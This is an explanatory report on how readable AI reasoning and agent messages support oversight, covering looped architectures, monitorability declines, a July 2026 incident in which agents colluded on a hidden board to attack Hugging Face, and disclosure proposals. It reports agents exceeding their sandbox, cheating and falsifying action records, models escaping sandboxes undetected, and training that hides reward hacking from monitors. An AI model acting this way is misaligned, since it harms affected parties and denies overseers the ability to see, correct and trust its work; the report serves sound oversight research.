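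Looping therefore probably contributed to the decline in Astra, mainly by reducing how much the model needs to write. Short and missing reasoning explains most of the loss in OpenAI's ordinary tests, so even an indirect contribution could be substantial. But OpenAI models with no reported looping were already becoming more capable without a chain of thought, and the change in control seems to have come at least partly from reinforcement learning. OpenAI could test looping's effect by training two smaller models on the same data with the same total compute, one looped and one not, and comparing how much each can do without writing out its reasoning.

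### What happened after Astra

OpenAI said at the launch that it would not accept further loss of monitoring beyond a limit unless it found new ways to show that its models were aligned. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published on 6 September, Pachocki then called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, and moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compares how well the newest model and its predecessors break into a simulated company network, but it doesn't measure whether their reasoning became easier or harder to monitor.

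In May, AISI warned that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode. On 2 December, it published broader results. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026), describes this as a particular concern for agents, because they work through long tasks with growing autonomy.

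The Chinese news outlet Phoenix (凤凰网科技) reported the main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). AISI put Astra's time horizon for mathematics without written reasoning at about 40 minutes, up from at most about 6 minutes for the models it had tested before. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI had no data on how often models do this in ordinary use.

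In another experiment, models tried to escape from a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. An unnamed developer's model, code-named DERWENT, escaped undetected in 32 percent of its attempts. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64 percent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 percent of all its runs. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

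The sandbox result is not direct evidence about legibility, because the monitor never saw any reasoning. It does show that the decline in monitorability isn't limited to OpenAI or to looped models. It also differs from OpenAI's finding that Astra's actions gave a monitor more evidence than Sol's did. The two organizations used different tasks, and a model's clumsiness in one task is weak evidence about its skill in another.

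### Have other developers followed?

By early December, a rival would have had only three months to copy OpenAI, which is a short time for a change in architecture. Some developers were moving in a similar direction independently, including Thinking Machines Lab with Inkling 2 Mini and Google DeepMind with DiffusionGemma. Neither model is evidence that a company gave up readable reasoning because a competitor had.

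According to draganover, Anthropic and OpenAI have both published the perplexity of their pretrained models, and both are discussing how to move beyond monitoring chains of thought. That could mean adding other safeguards, such as reading a model's internal activity, while still protecting the written reasoning. It could also reduce the incentive to protect that reasoning, because a company that expects it to become less informative anyway gives up less by adopting an opaque design. Other companies may reason the same way.

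Outsiders have trouble comparing the companies. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators that developers could publish: how natural the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much misbehavior a monitor detects, and how much access to the reasoning improves the monitor's performance. In an audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, no company disclosed all four. OpenAI's detailed figures on Astra may therefore make the company look worse than a competitor that measured or published less.

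### What is known about messages between agents

The system card has a short section on agents that communicate without being asked to. OpenAI began this work after several of its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing in July 2026. According to Kahn, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the few ways OpenAI and outside evaluators could reconstruct what had happened.

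OpenAI first looked for signs that agents were thinking about contacting each other, using problems very similar to those in the incident. In a sample of Sol's runs, 43 percent contained some speculation about other agents and how to reach them. Under 4 percent of Astra's runs did, and Astra arguably tried to make contact in 0.2 percent. These figures come from reading the models' private reasoning, so a model that writes less will also write less about other agents. OpenAI found the same weakness elsewhere in the document.

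A second test measured behavior. OpenAI gave an agent a browsing task and left a simulated message board where the agent could find it, with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Both models found the board in at least 97.5 percent of runs. Sol engaged with it in 84 percent and followed the instructions in 52 percent. Astra engaged with it in 27 percent and never followed them. This is better evidence that Astra is less easily led by other agents, at least when their messages are suspicious and the test resembles an incident OpenAI had already studied.

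The agents in the message-board test communicated in text, but OpenAI did not measure whether the messages were legible, or whether a person would understand them as the receiving agent did. Its published measurements also leave out the most relevant setting, communication between agents working for the same user, which OpenAI noticed in Codex, its coding tool, during internal testing. Those agents are the closest equivalent to the planner and coder in the calendar example, and they run on OpenAI's own servers, where it would be easiest to replace text with vectors.

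Looping doesn't create a channel between agents, but it might still affect what they write to each other. An agent that can do 30 minutes of mathematics without writing can send its conclusion without the reasoning. The message would be legible but would give an overseer little to check. Astra's compressed style could also spread from its private reasoning to its messages, especially if developers trained its copies to work together. Neither effect has been shown, and a test would have to compare what Sol and Astra write to other agents on the same task.

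Ward and colleagues suggest that three minutes of silent reasoning might be enough for a single decision, such as whether to obey an instruction, but probably not for a complicated plan to collude with other copies of the model. They expected 25 minutes to allow much more subversion. Astra has exceeded 25 minutes in mathematics, but skill at competition problems may not carry over to planning with other agents, which would also require coordinating without saying anything suspicious.

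### How much of the forecast has come true?

The case supports the claim that commercial pressure can outweigh a public commitment to readable reasoning, at least for a small step. OpenAI reportedly adopted a more opaque design to lower its costs, a year after its chief scientist helped warn about such changes. It also seems to have limited the step because of that commitment, since a company that cared only about performance would have had less reason to keep the depth near GPT-4's. But more loops may also have brought too little benefit or slowed training too much, and Pachocki's statement doesn't show whether OpenAI limited the depth for these reasons or out of restraint.

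The forecasts were less accurate about how legibility would be lost. AI 2027 and most of the prediction markets focused on when a company would switch to neuralese, as if the change would happen all at once. So far the loss has been gradual, and much of it may come from better pretraining and more reinforcement learning, which companies would pursue even if nobody had thought of neuralese. A market on neuralese could therefore resolve as "no" even as written reasoning became steadily less useful to an overseer.

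Whether one company's gain from looping pushes its rivals to adopt it remains untested. To test this, researchers would need to know how much looping saved OpenAI and whether a rival adopted it to avoid falling behind. The forecast about messages is even further from being tested, because OpenAI's agents could start passing each other their caches without changing Astra's score on any test of its private reasoning.

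## How much oversight do readable messages provide?

Readable messages and reasoning can show an overseer what a group of agents intends before it acts, but only if someone reads them and is ready to intervene. In the best-documented case, from July 2026, OpenAI's agents planned an attack on Hugging Face in text that people could largely follow. OpenAI was not monitoring that text and noticed suspicious activity only eight days after the break-in began.

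Evidence that reading a model's reasoning helps monitors predates the incident. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers compared monitors that see a model's reasoning with monitors that see only its actions. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites this among several studies in which access to the reasoning substantially improved monitoring, and *Monitoring Monitorability* later found the same advantage in practical settings. These studies all concern one model's private reasoning. OpenAI explains that training favors whatever reasoning helps the model reach a high-scoring answer, so the text tends to contain the thinking behind the answer. A message between agents only has to help its recipient, so it can leave out the sender's motive.

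### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but the agents found they could leave notes for each other in a shared service that supplied software packages. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

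Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. They quickly worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but they wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Their actions alone would have suggested that they were stealing answers. An AI classifier reviewed a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it judged that about 60 mainly wanted information about the scorer and about 30 mainly wanted task solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR had no time to check these classifications in detail.

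The agents' reasoning revealed their motives, and their messages showed how they influenced each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. In another exchange, an agent asked whether it could email a dataset's owner, a second agent refused permission, and the first obeyed. If the agents had exchanged vectors instead of text, an overseer would have had to rely on each agent restating in its own reasoning what the others had told it.

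However, the messages were only partly legible, even though they consisted of words. Agents ran words together in capitals and took names from their task numbers. In the first message on the main board, an agent asked for ideas because a bug had "no consumer", meaning that nothing in the program used the bug's output. METR found such messages hard to interpret without a lot of context, yet other agents often seemed to understand them at once, perhaps because they were similar models working on similar tasks. Most entries on the board were pieces of encoded files. Investigators identified 5,855 files, decoded 4,489 and inspected far fewer, so a rule requiring agents to write text would not have made everything on the board readable.

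Investigators made sense of the messages by tracing them to the agents that wrote and read them and using those agents' private reasoning as context. If a norm required readable messages but let each agent reason in vectors, investigators would lose much of that context.

### Warnings that did not stop the agents

People at OpenAI had seen the message board long before the attack. An agent left the first note on 12 May, during training, and later that month an internal team saw an agent using the board. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about network activity. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to agents using the package service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

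By 5 July, agents had taken administrator control of the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board. But the leaders of the response did not understand how significant the agents' communication was. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board the next day. They broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

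OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made this estimate after using the incident to make its monitors better at recognizing such behavior, and it did not say how many false alarms the system would have raised. The system also examines actions, so the estimate does not show how much reading the text would have contributed. Staff might have dismissed the alert anyway, as they did in June.

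OpenAI has since required monitoring of models' reasoning whenever it trains or tests them with tools, if they are at least as capable as Sol. If staff receive a severe alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The pause rule may matter as much as the monitor, because the people who received the information in June were not required to stop anything.

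### More text than people can read

METR received about 1,300 transcripts, many of them several million tokens long. If each had only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript and more than 30 working years for all of them.

Reading the messages would have been a much smaller job. There were about 63,000, not counting files, and one person could read them in six or seven weeks at 15 seconds each. In the first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, so two people could have read them as they arrived. They would have struggled with the jargon but still seen that agents supposed to be working alone were asking each other for help. This is a practical argument for a norm about messages, even if nobody can read all the reasoning behind them.

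METR relied on Sol agents to read the transcripts, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits over six days. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The Sol agents also often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR could not rule out that Sol had misled it deliberately, since copies of Sol had taken part in the incident. Greenblatt wrote that the investigators missed central parts of the story until their third visit. He thinks the difficulty of overseeing agents is growing faster than the help from better AI, and he lists the agents' use of natural language among the advantages that may not last.

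Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, objects that detecting misbehavior in one transcript is different from raising useful alarms across millions. One reason is that false alarms can far outnumber real ones. Suppose 100 runs in a million are dangerous, and a monitor catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. The monitor would raise 95 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms would point to a dangerous run.

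The objection is weaker for large groups that misbehave together, because an overseer needs to catch only one member. If a monitor had just a 10 percent chance of catching each agent, and its errors were independent, the chance of it missing all of 50 agents would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. Copies of one model tend to write alike, so the errors would be correlated and the true figure would be higher. The greater danger is a single agent, or a few, whose messages look like ordinary work.

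### When the text looks innocent

*Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. The planner's misleading line about time zones in the calendar example would cause this problem, because a person could read every word and see nothing wrong.

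A monitor can fail because the text lacks the relevant information, which a better monitor would not fix, or because the monitor misses information that is there. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* shows that a statistical link between reasoning and output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because the monitor must also extract the information and judge it correctly. A norm requiring readable messages makes extraction easier but does not make the sender include its reasons.

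Training can make a model's reasoning look more innocent even if the developer never grades that reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this happens when a developer rewards only safe-looking outputs. The model may generalize and make its reasoning look safe too. Also, because each token depends on earlier ones, safe-looking reasoning may lead to safe-looking outputs more often, so training reinforces both. The paper's two countermeasures improved the tradeoff between monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training.

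This is a bigger problem for messages than for reasoning. Developers train agents to make their messages look good, as they do with other outputs, so a log of messages is more likely than a log of reasoning to reflect what training rewarded. The Hugging Face agents wrote frankly on their board, but OpenAI had not intended the board to exist and was not grading their posts.

### Is readable reasoning too fragile to rely on?

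Joshua Achiam, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, considers the method too fragile for a long-term safeguard. The decline in frontier models' monitorability supports this view, as do experiments in which Anwar and colleagues deliberately damaged models' reasoning. In one, they trained a model to reason more briefly, and its reasoning on science questions became less complete. In another, they reproduced earlier work in which a model read documents about a monitor and the threat of a shutdown. The model learned to deny product defects while making its strategy harder to detect, without seeing any examples of hidden reasoning.

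They then tried to repair the damage with further training. If X is the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the output, their method increases

I(O; Z | X),

the conditional mutual information. This is how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output, beyond what the prompt already reveals. The model answers each prompt n times, and the reward for attempt i is

r_i = (1/|o_i|) · [ log p(o_i | x, z_i) − log( (1/n) Σ_k p(o_i | x, z_k) ) ],

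where |o_i| is the length of the output in tokens. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the other attempts.

Suppose the planner makes four attempts at the calendar task. In one, it writes that it will edit a file only to make the test pass, and then does so. If that edit has a probability of 0.8 after this reasoning and 0.1 after the reasoning in each of the other three attempts, the average is 0.275 and the part in square brackets is log(0.8/0.275) ≈ 1.07. If all four attempts contained the same vague reasoning, the edit would be equally likely after each, and the reward would be zero.

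The method focuses on the least informative 75 percent of attempts. It also penalizes the model for changing which outputs follow from a given piece of reasoning, to discourage it from inventing a private code. It uses no monitor or labels for bad behavior, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool.

The table shows results from three experiments and from a control in which Anwar and colleagues simply rewarded longer reasoning. In the coding experiment, cheating meant passing the visible tests without solving the problem. Balanced accuracy is the average of a monitor's accuracy on safe answers and its accuracy on unsafe answers.

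| Experiment | Measure | Before | After | Longer reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Cheating that the monitor catches | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Coding | False alarms | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| Coding | Genuine solutions | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Product defects | Denials that the monitor catches | 39.5% | 93.1% | 38.8% |
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | Text monitor's balanced accuracy | 63.8% | 74.6% | 58.6% |

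The model in the HarmBench experiment had not been deliberately damaged, so the method can improve ordinary models as well as repair damaged ones. For the model that had learned to reason briefly, the method recovered 56 percent of the lost monitorability on science questions while keeping 80 percent of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24 percent. Legibility and short reasoning therefore still conflict, though less than they first appear to.

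These results weaken the fragility objection but do not remove it. In the coding experiment, the monitor still missed more than 60 percent of the remaining cheating. Much of the improvement came from the model cheating less, not from it admitting cheating more often. Its cheating rate fell from 86 to 27 percent of attempts. On another set of harmful requests, the text monitor's overall accuracy rose, but its score for identifying unsafe answers fell slightly. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tested three other training methods and also found general improvement, but the gains varied and its two measures sometimes gave conflicting results on individual tasks.

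Anwar and colleagues do not know whether the gains would persist after further training or in a model that actively tried to evade monitoring. They also used models well behind the frontier, and frontier models are getting better at working without writing. If a model does not need to write its plan down, training can encourage it to do so but cannot make the text necessary.

A developer could try the same approach on messages by treating the message as Z and the receiving agent's action as O. That would reward messages that make the receiver's next step predictable, but a person might still not understand them, since two copies of a model might already share a shorthand. Anwar and colleagues also expect scoring alternatives to require a lot of computation for agents that work over many steps.

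### Could defending readable text backfire?

Someone who helped write a policy paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) has suggested that defending readable reasoning could backfire. If regulators or customers judged companies by how clean their agents' logs looked, companies would have a reason to train agents to produce clean logs. Research cited by Anwar and colleagues found that training directly against a monitor can teach a model to keep misbehaving while writing about it less openly. A norm in favor of readable reasoning could then lead to logs that people can read but that no longer reveal misbehavior.

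The other danger is false confidence. A company with readable logs might give its agents more freedom, or spend less on network security, than if it knew it could not see what they were doing.

Neither is a strong reason to abandon readable text. A norm can require companies to use text and keep the logs without rewarding agents for what the logs contain, and companies can check the logs against evidence that the agents did not write. False confidence is harder to prevent, but it was not the problem in the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI failed to look at most of the text.

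### Watching actions and internal states

Monitoring actions does not depend on what agents choose to write. OpenAI has a system in which a second model reviews an agent's requests for elevated permissions. In preliminary experiments on runs from the incident, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This suggests a company could have stopped much of the attack without reading any messages.

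Actions usually give less warning than messages, though, and they don't show why the agent took them. An agent reading a public web page could be looking for documentation or for stolen passwords. Each step of a plan divided among hundreds of agents may look harmless on its own. Some misbehavior, such as sandbagging, may involve no suspicious action.

Records of actions can be false too. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR examined, agents had falsified some actions or results, apparently to see whether they could fool the scorer. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, though it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents showed little interest in altering their reasoning, perhaps because they did not expect the scorer to read it. In this incident, the reasoning was therefore in one respect more reliable than the record of their actions.

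A developer can also read a model's internal states, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to recognize a concept in them. In Anwar and colleagues' HarmBench experiment, a probe predicted unsafe answers with a balanced accuracy of 71.4 percent, compared with 63.8 percent for the text monitor. Their training, which made the model's reasoning more informative, raised the probe's accuracy to 80.2 percent and the text monitor's to 74.6 percent.

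In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) argues that the Hugging Face investigation needed evidence from the research model's internal states. Neither OpenAI's report nor METR's mentions any attempt to read them, and METR could not query the model afterwards. As an example of what text can miss, Henry describes Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model misbehaved in none of 100 scenarios, but it often said it suspected a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that suspicion, it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9 percent of cases. Anthropic did not take this as evidence of scheming, but someone who read only the original transcripts would have estimated a rate of zero.

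Probes have serious limits, as Henry acknowledges. A probe can show that a concept is present without showing how the model will use it. Researchers have reduced a probe's detection rate to zero when they had access to the probe or controlled the model's training. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques work poorly with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought, conditions that closely match the Hugging Face incident.

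If agents exchanged vectors, people would have to rely mainly on probes or translators to learn what a message meant. A probe detects only what someone trained it to detect, and before May 2026 OpenAI had little reason to train one to detect agents building a message board. With text, investigators could search the same messages after the attack for things nobody had thought to look for before.

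## What norms have been proposed for developers?

Under most proposed norms, developers would measure how well people can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results and count any loss of legibility against a new design. The norms are voluntary, and those that laboratory staff helped write allow developers to trade legibility for performance. They also mostly concern reasoning inside one model. The main exception is a proposal that Redwood Research published in September 2026, under which companies would also disclose whether their agents send each other vectors.

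### Weighing legibility against other goals

In July 2025, Korbak and colleagues asked frontier developers to agree on tests of monitorability, publish the results in each model's system card, and use the scores when deciding what to train and release. The group included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, who signed as individuals and not for their employers.

Their examples show that this leaves developers considerable freedom. A developer could still choose an architecture without readable reasoning, as long as it recorded the decision in the system card of any model it deployed. If monitorability fell during training, the developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. But if training the reasoning directly made a model far better aligned and only slightly harder to monitor, the developer might accept the reduced monitorability. For this reason,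 they warned that a firm promise to keep chains of thought as they are could rule out better safety methods.

OpenAI followed much of this advice with Astra. It tested the model's monitorability, reported that it had declined substantially, and released the model anyway. But as of October, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, OpenAI had not categorically confirmed the looped design, so outsiders lacked a clear account of its architectural decision.

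In January, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) proposed similar norms for the whole industry. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum to work on frontier model safety. The Forum asks developers to treat monitorability as a key safety feature and to publish evaluations of it. It also asks them, "all else equal", not to train chains of thought to "look nice" and, until interpretability tools can provide similar insight, to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial thought.

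A norm that holds only when all else is equal would seldom apply, because developers consider looping to make a model cheaper or more capable. The brief goes somewhat further by calling the harm to monitoring a "significant con" of latent reasoning. It suggests that a developer might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. But it gives no method for deciding harder cases, such as a large saving in cost for a moderate loss of legibility, and it says other considerations may override its recommendations. It would therefore be difficult to show that OpenAI, or anyone else, had broken this norm.

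The preference for written reasoning makes the most sense for tasks that a model cannot do without it. The speaker in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk published by FAR.AI, argues that models are often quite faithful on very difficult tasks. On this view, researchers overstate unfaithfulness because they test models on questions where the reasoning is only for show. An architecture that does more computation before it writes makes some difficult tasks easy enough to do without written reasoning, which weakens monitoring even if the model's honesty doesn't change.

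Google DeepMind has since published evidence for the norm against training reasoning to look nice. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the safety report for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon model, which describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that put direct pressure on the chain of thought. Signs of reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the task) became 26 percent more common in the model's solutions, while hacking-related words in its reasoning became 61 percent less common. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was not visible, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate.

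This norm is hard to extend to messages between agents, because messages are outputs and developers must choose what to reward when training them. Developers who reward messages for looking clear and innocent risk repeating the problem in Google DeepMind's run, but if they reward only what the receiving agent achieves, the agents may develop a private code, as the small networks in the 2017 driving game did. Neither the position paper nor the brief addresses this choice.

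### How to count the steps nobody can read

A norm about architecture needs a way to tell which designs require written reasoning. Counting layers is imprecise because engineers can disagree about what a layer is. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) borrows a more precise measure from the theory of computation.

A model's computation can be broken into small operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. These operations form a circuit, and the circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output. Depth is also the number of steps the computation would need with unlimited processors working in parallel. For example, adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

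In their example, a tiny network has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The depth is:

- 2 for the first hidden layer (multiply the input by a weight, then apply a simple function)
- 4 for the second (multiply, add four products in two steps, then apply the function)
- 3 for the output (multiply, then add four products in two steps)

The total is 9. Another circuit might compute the same result in fewer steps, so the formal definition uses the shallowest one:

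Depth(f) = min over circuits C of [ max over paths P in C of Length(P) ].

Here f is the function that the network computes. The definition limits the size of the circuit because a huge table of ready-made answers would otherwise count as very shallow. Nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a real model, but any working circuit gives an upper limit. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google DeepMind, the upper limit is 11,322 + 20 · log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. This is 11,662 at the model's maximum length of 131,072 tokens. The strict definition of neuralese has a threshold of 10,000, but it does not apply here because it counts heavy operations, which are much larger than these steps.

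The last stage is to mark the points where a person can read what the model is doing, which in an ordinary model are the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the depth of the computation between one readable point and the next. Because the count restarts at each token, Gemma's opaque serial depth stays at or below 11,662 even if it reasons in text for a hundred thousand tokens.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to decide what counts as readable. One is to test whether a monitor can answer questions about the model from what the model produces at a given point. The other is to ask what the model learned to produce there. The developer can run the test only after training the model.

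Redwood Research builds on the other approach, so that a developer can calculate the depth before training begins. Its version counts a point as readable if the model first learned to produce human material there, such as text, code or images. The tokens must get their meaning from that early training, and the developer must not modify the model to use them to encode something else. Training also must not treat the tokens as continuous numbers and send corrections backwards through them.

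The condition about codes matters for messages because two agents could exchange vectors while their log appeared to contain ordinary prose. Researchers can train one model to describe another model's internal vectors as text, and a second model to turn the text back into vectors. Redwood counts such text as opaque.

Redwood considered also requiring the text to remain legible, but decided against it because the requirement would give developers a reason to train the reasoning to look clean and would prevent them from knowing their model's depth in advance. As a result, a low depth does not indicate whether a person can understand the text.

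### The count for two agents

Suppose the planner and the coder in the calendar example are copies of an ordinary model. It has 60 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, and it can handle 65,536 tokens at once. For such a model, Redwood gives the approximation

depth ≈ layers × (4 · log₂ width + log₂ length + 17).

This comes to 60 × (48 + 16 + 17) = 4,860. The count for the pair depends on how they communicate:

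| What the agents exchange | Calculation | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Text, any number of messages | one pass through the model | 4,860 |
| One hidden state, from the planner's last layer to the coder's first | 2 × 4,860 | 9,720 |
| Twenty hidden states in turn, with no text between them | 21 × 4,860 | 102,060 |
| One hidden state, after each agent has thought in vectors for 80 passes | 160 × 4,860 | 777,600 |
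| The planner's full key-value cache | 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) | 4,920 |

When agents exchange hidden states, each message adds another 60 layers to the depth of the computation. Text messages don't add depth because the coder starts from words that anyone can read. A single vector message only doubles the number of layers, so the long runs come from repeated exchanges or from agents that also reason in vectors.

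The cache barely changes the count, even though it gives the coder far more numbers than a single hidden state does. The coder's 30th layer reads what the planner's 30th layer stored, so the computation continues upwards and never returns to the start. The small increase comes from the extra tokens the coder must take into account. A limit on depth would therefore allow the kind of vector message easiest to send between copies of one model. The Forum's preference would allow it too, since each agent would still need text for any long chain of reasoning.

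Redwood acknowledges this gap, and its other proposed measure, total computation without readable text, would reveal it. If each agent performs F operations, the total is F for the pair when they exchange text, 2F when they share a cache, and 1,000F for a thousand agents that share caches.

Shared memory stored as vectors is worse on both counts. One agent can read an item, work on it and store the result for another agent to continue. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that model size then doesn't limit the depth, because an item may be the product of any number of earlier rounds. The fictional company in AI 2027 uses this kind of memory.

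Depth measures how much room a model has for hidden reasoning, which the model may not use. The count can also overstate that room. Redwood Research found that 12,200 steps in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, came from repeatedly adjusting 16 numbers at a time, which could hardly conceal a plan. The results also depend on which operations count as one step. Redwood puts Gemma 3 1B at no more than 1,954 steps, while Google DeepMind's method gives 4,490. Redwood therefore suggests that companies report a secret model's depth as a multiple of an open model's, using the same method for both.

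These problems matter less for large changes. No open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 on Redwood's count. If recent trends continue, depth will grow about 22% a year, so a developer that doubles a model's depth by looping it adds as much depth as about three and a half years of ordinary growth.

### Telling outsiders about the architecture

A week after Astra's release, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asked companies to report opaque serial depth regularly. The request covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model from six months earlier, including unreleased research prototypes. Prototypes matter because a company can abandon a design more easily before it has built products on it.

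Measuring depth can't reveal whether agents share a cache, so the proposal also calls for companies to disclose whether their agents communicate in vectors, store shared memories as vectors or receive parts of each other's caches. These disclosures would cover the channel that forecasters expect to change first, and they would be easy to make, since a company presumably knows how it has connected its own agents.

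Outside evaluators would check the reports but wouldn't necessarily see the designs. Redwood thinks interviews with employees might be enough if they could also report false statements to the evaluators. This would protect trade secrets, but it relies on employees knowing about a hidden channel and being willing to mention it.

Companies could also, or instead, report no-CoT capability, which is what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. They would estimate how much a new design or training method improves this capability and how much it improves the model overall. An unusually large gain in no-CoT capability would be a warning sign, whatever the architecture. This measure would also reflect changes that depth does not reflect, such as better pretraining.

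Redwood also wants companies to share their evidence about monitorability, perhaps every six months, and let outside experts see the full results and run their own tests. In one suggested test, a model tries to complete an ordinary task and a malicious side task without alerting a monitor. Researchers would start with a simple instruction to avoid detection, then improve the instruction, and finally train the model to hide what it was doing. The outline covers reasoning and actions but not messages. Researchers could test those by giving the planner a secret and measuring how often the secret reached the coder without a monitor noticing.

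Finally, each company would publish a policy explaining which designs it thinks could make models harder to monitor, what evidence would show that a particular design does not, and how it weighs monitorability against performance. Redwood would like the policy to set similar criteria for opaque communication between agents. It also wants companies to disclose roughly how many researchers and how much computing power they devote to designs that could make models harder to monitor.

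None of this would stop a company from connecting its agents with vectors, but it would let others find out while the practice was still new, which is more than the position paper or the Forum's brief would achieve. Companies have taken a few steps in this direction. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, some gave METR access to the raw reasoning of internal models in a trial assessment. Anthropic said in October that it would "generally seek" to give evaluators architectural details that were highly relevant to a risk assessment, though it worried about leaks. Pachocki used a similar measure when he said that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, but this was the company's own description of its models.

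### Five indicators and an audit

The four indicators in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* first appeared in July 2026 at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, along with a request that developers give outsiders access to the raw reasoning. A November update makes that access a fifth indicator and also calls for details of the model's basic architecture. Without those details, a company could release pages of readable reasoning from a model that did most of its thinking outside that text.

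The original four scores are naturalness (whether the text is readable), faithfulness, detection (whether a monitor catches harm) and uplift (whether that monitor does better than one that sees only actions). They form a chain, so if naturalness fails, for example, the later scores will probably be lower too.

Researchers need several tests of faithfulness because reasoning can mislead in different ways. They can plant hints and alter the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. They can also reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If performance drops after the rewording, the exact wording may have carried hidden information.

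The authors chose the indicators from 21 candidates, which they scored from 1 to 5 on qualities such as informativeness and ease of verification. Access to the reasoning got 22 points out of 25. Architectural details got 17, with only 2 out of 5 for how likely companies were to agree. The authors still included architectural details because access alone can't show whether a model needs its written reasoning. They also considered asking whether a company had a tool to translate neuralese, but no validated translator exists.

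The audit in the November update covers disclosures up to the middle of October:

| Indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside access and architecture | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Naturalness | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Detection | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Uplift | Full | Full | Full |

The update takes this as evidence that companies could report the full set, since at least one has reported on every indicator. That is somewhat generous, because uplift is the only indicator on which any company has full marks. The companies also use different tasks and definitions, so a better score may only reflect an easier test. And an indicator can't help until someone has designed a test for it. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had very strong control over its chain of thought, but nobody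 knew this when it was released because the benchmark did not yet exist.

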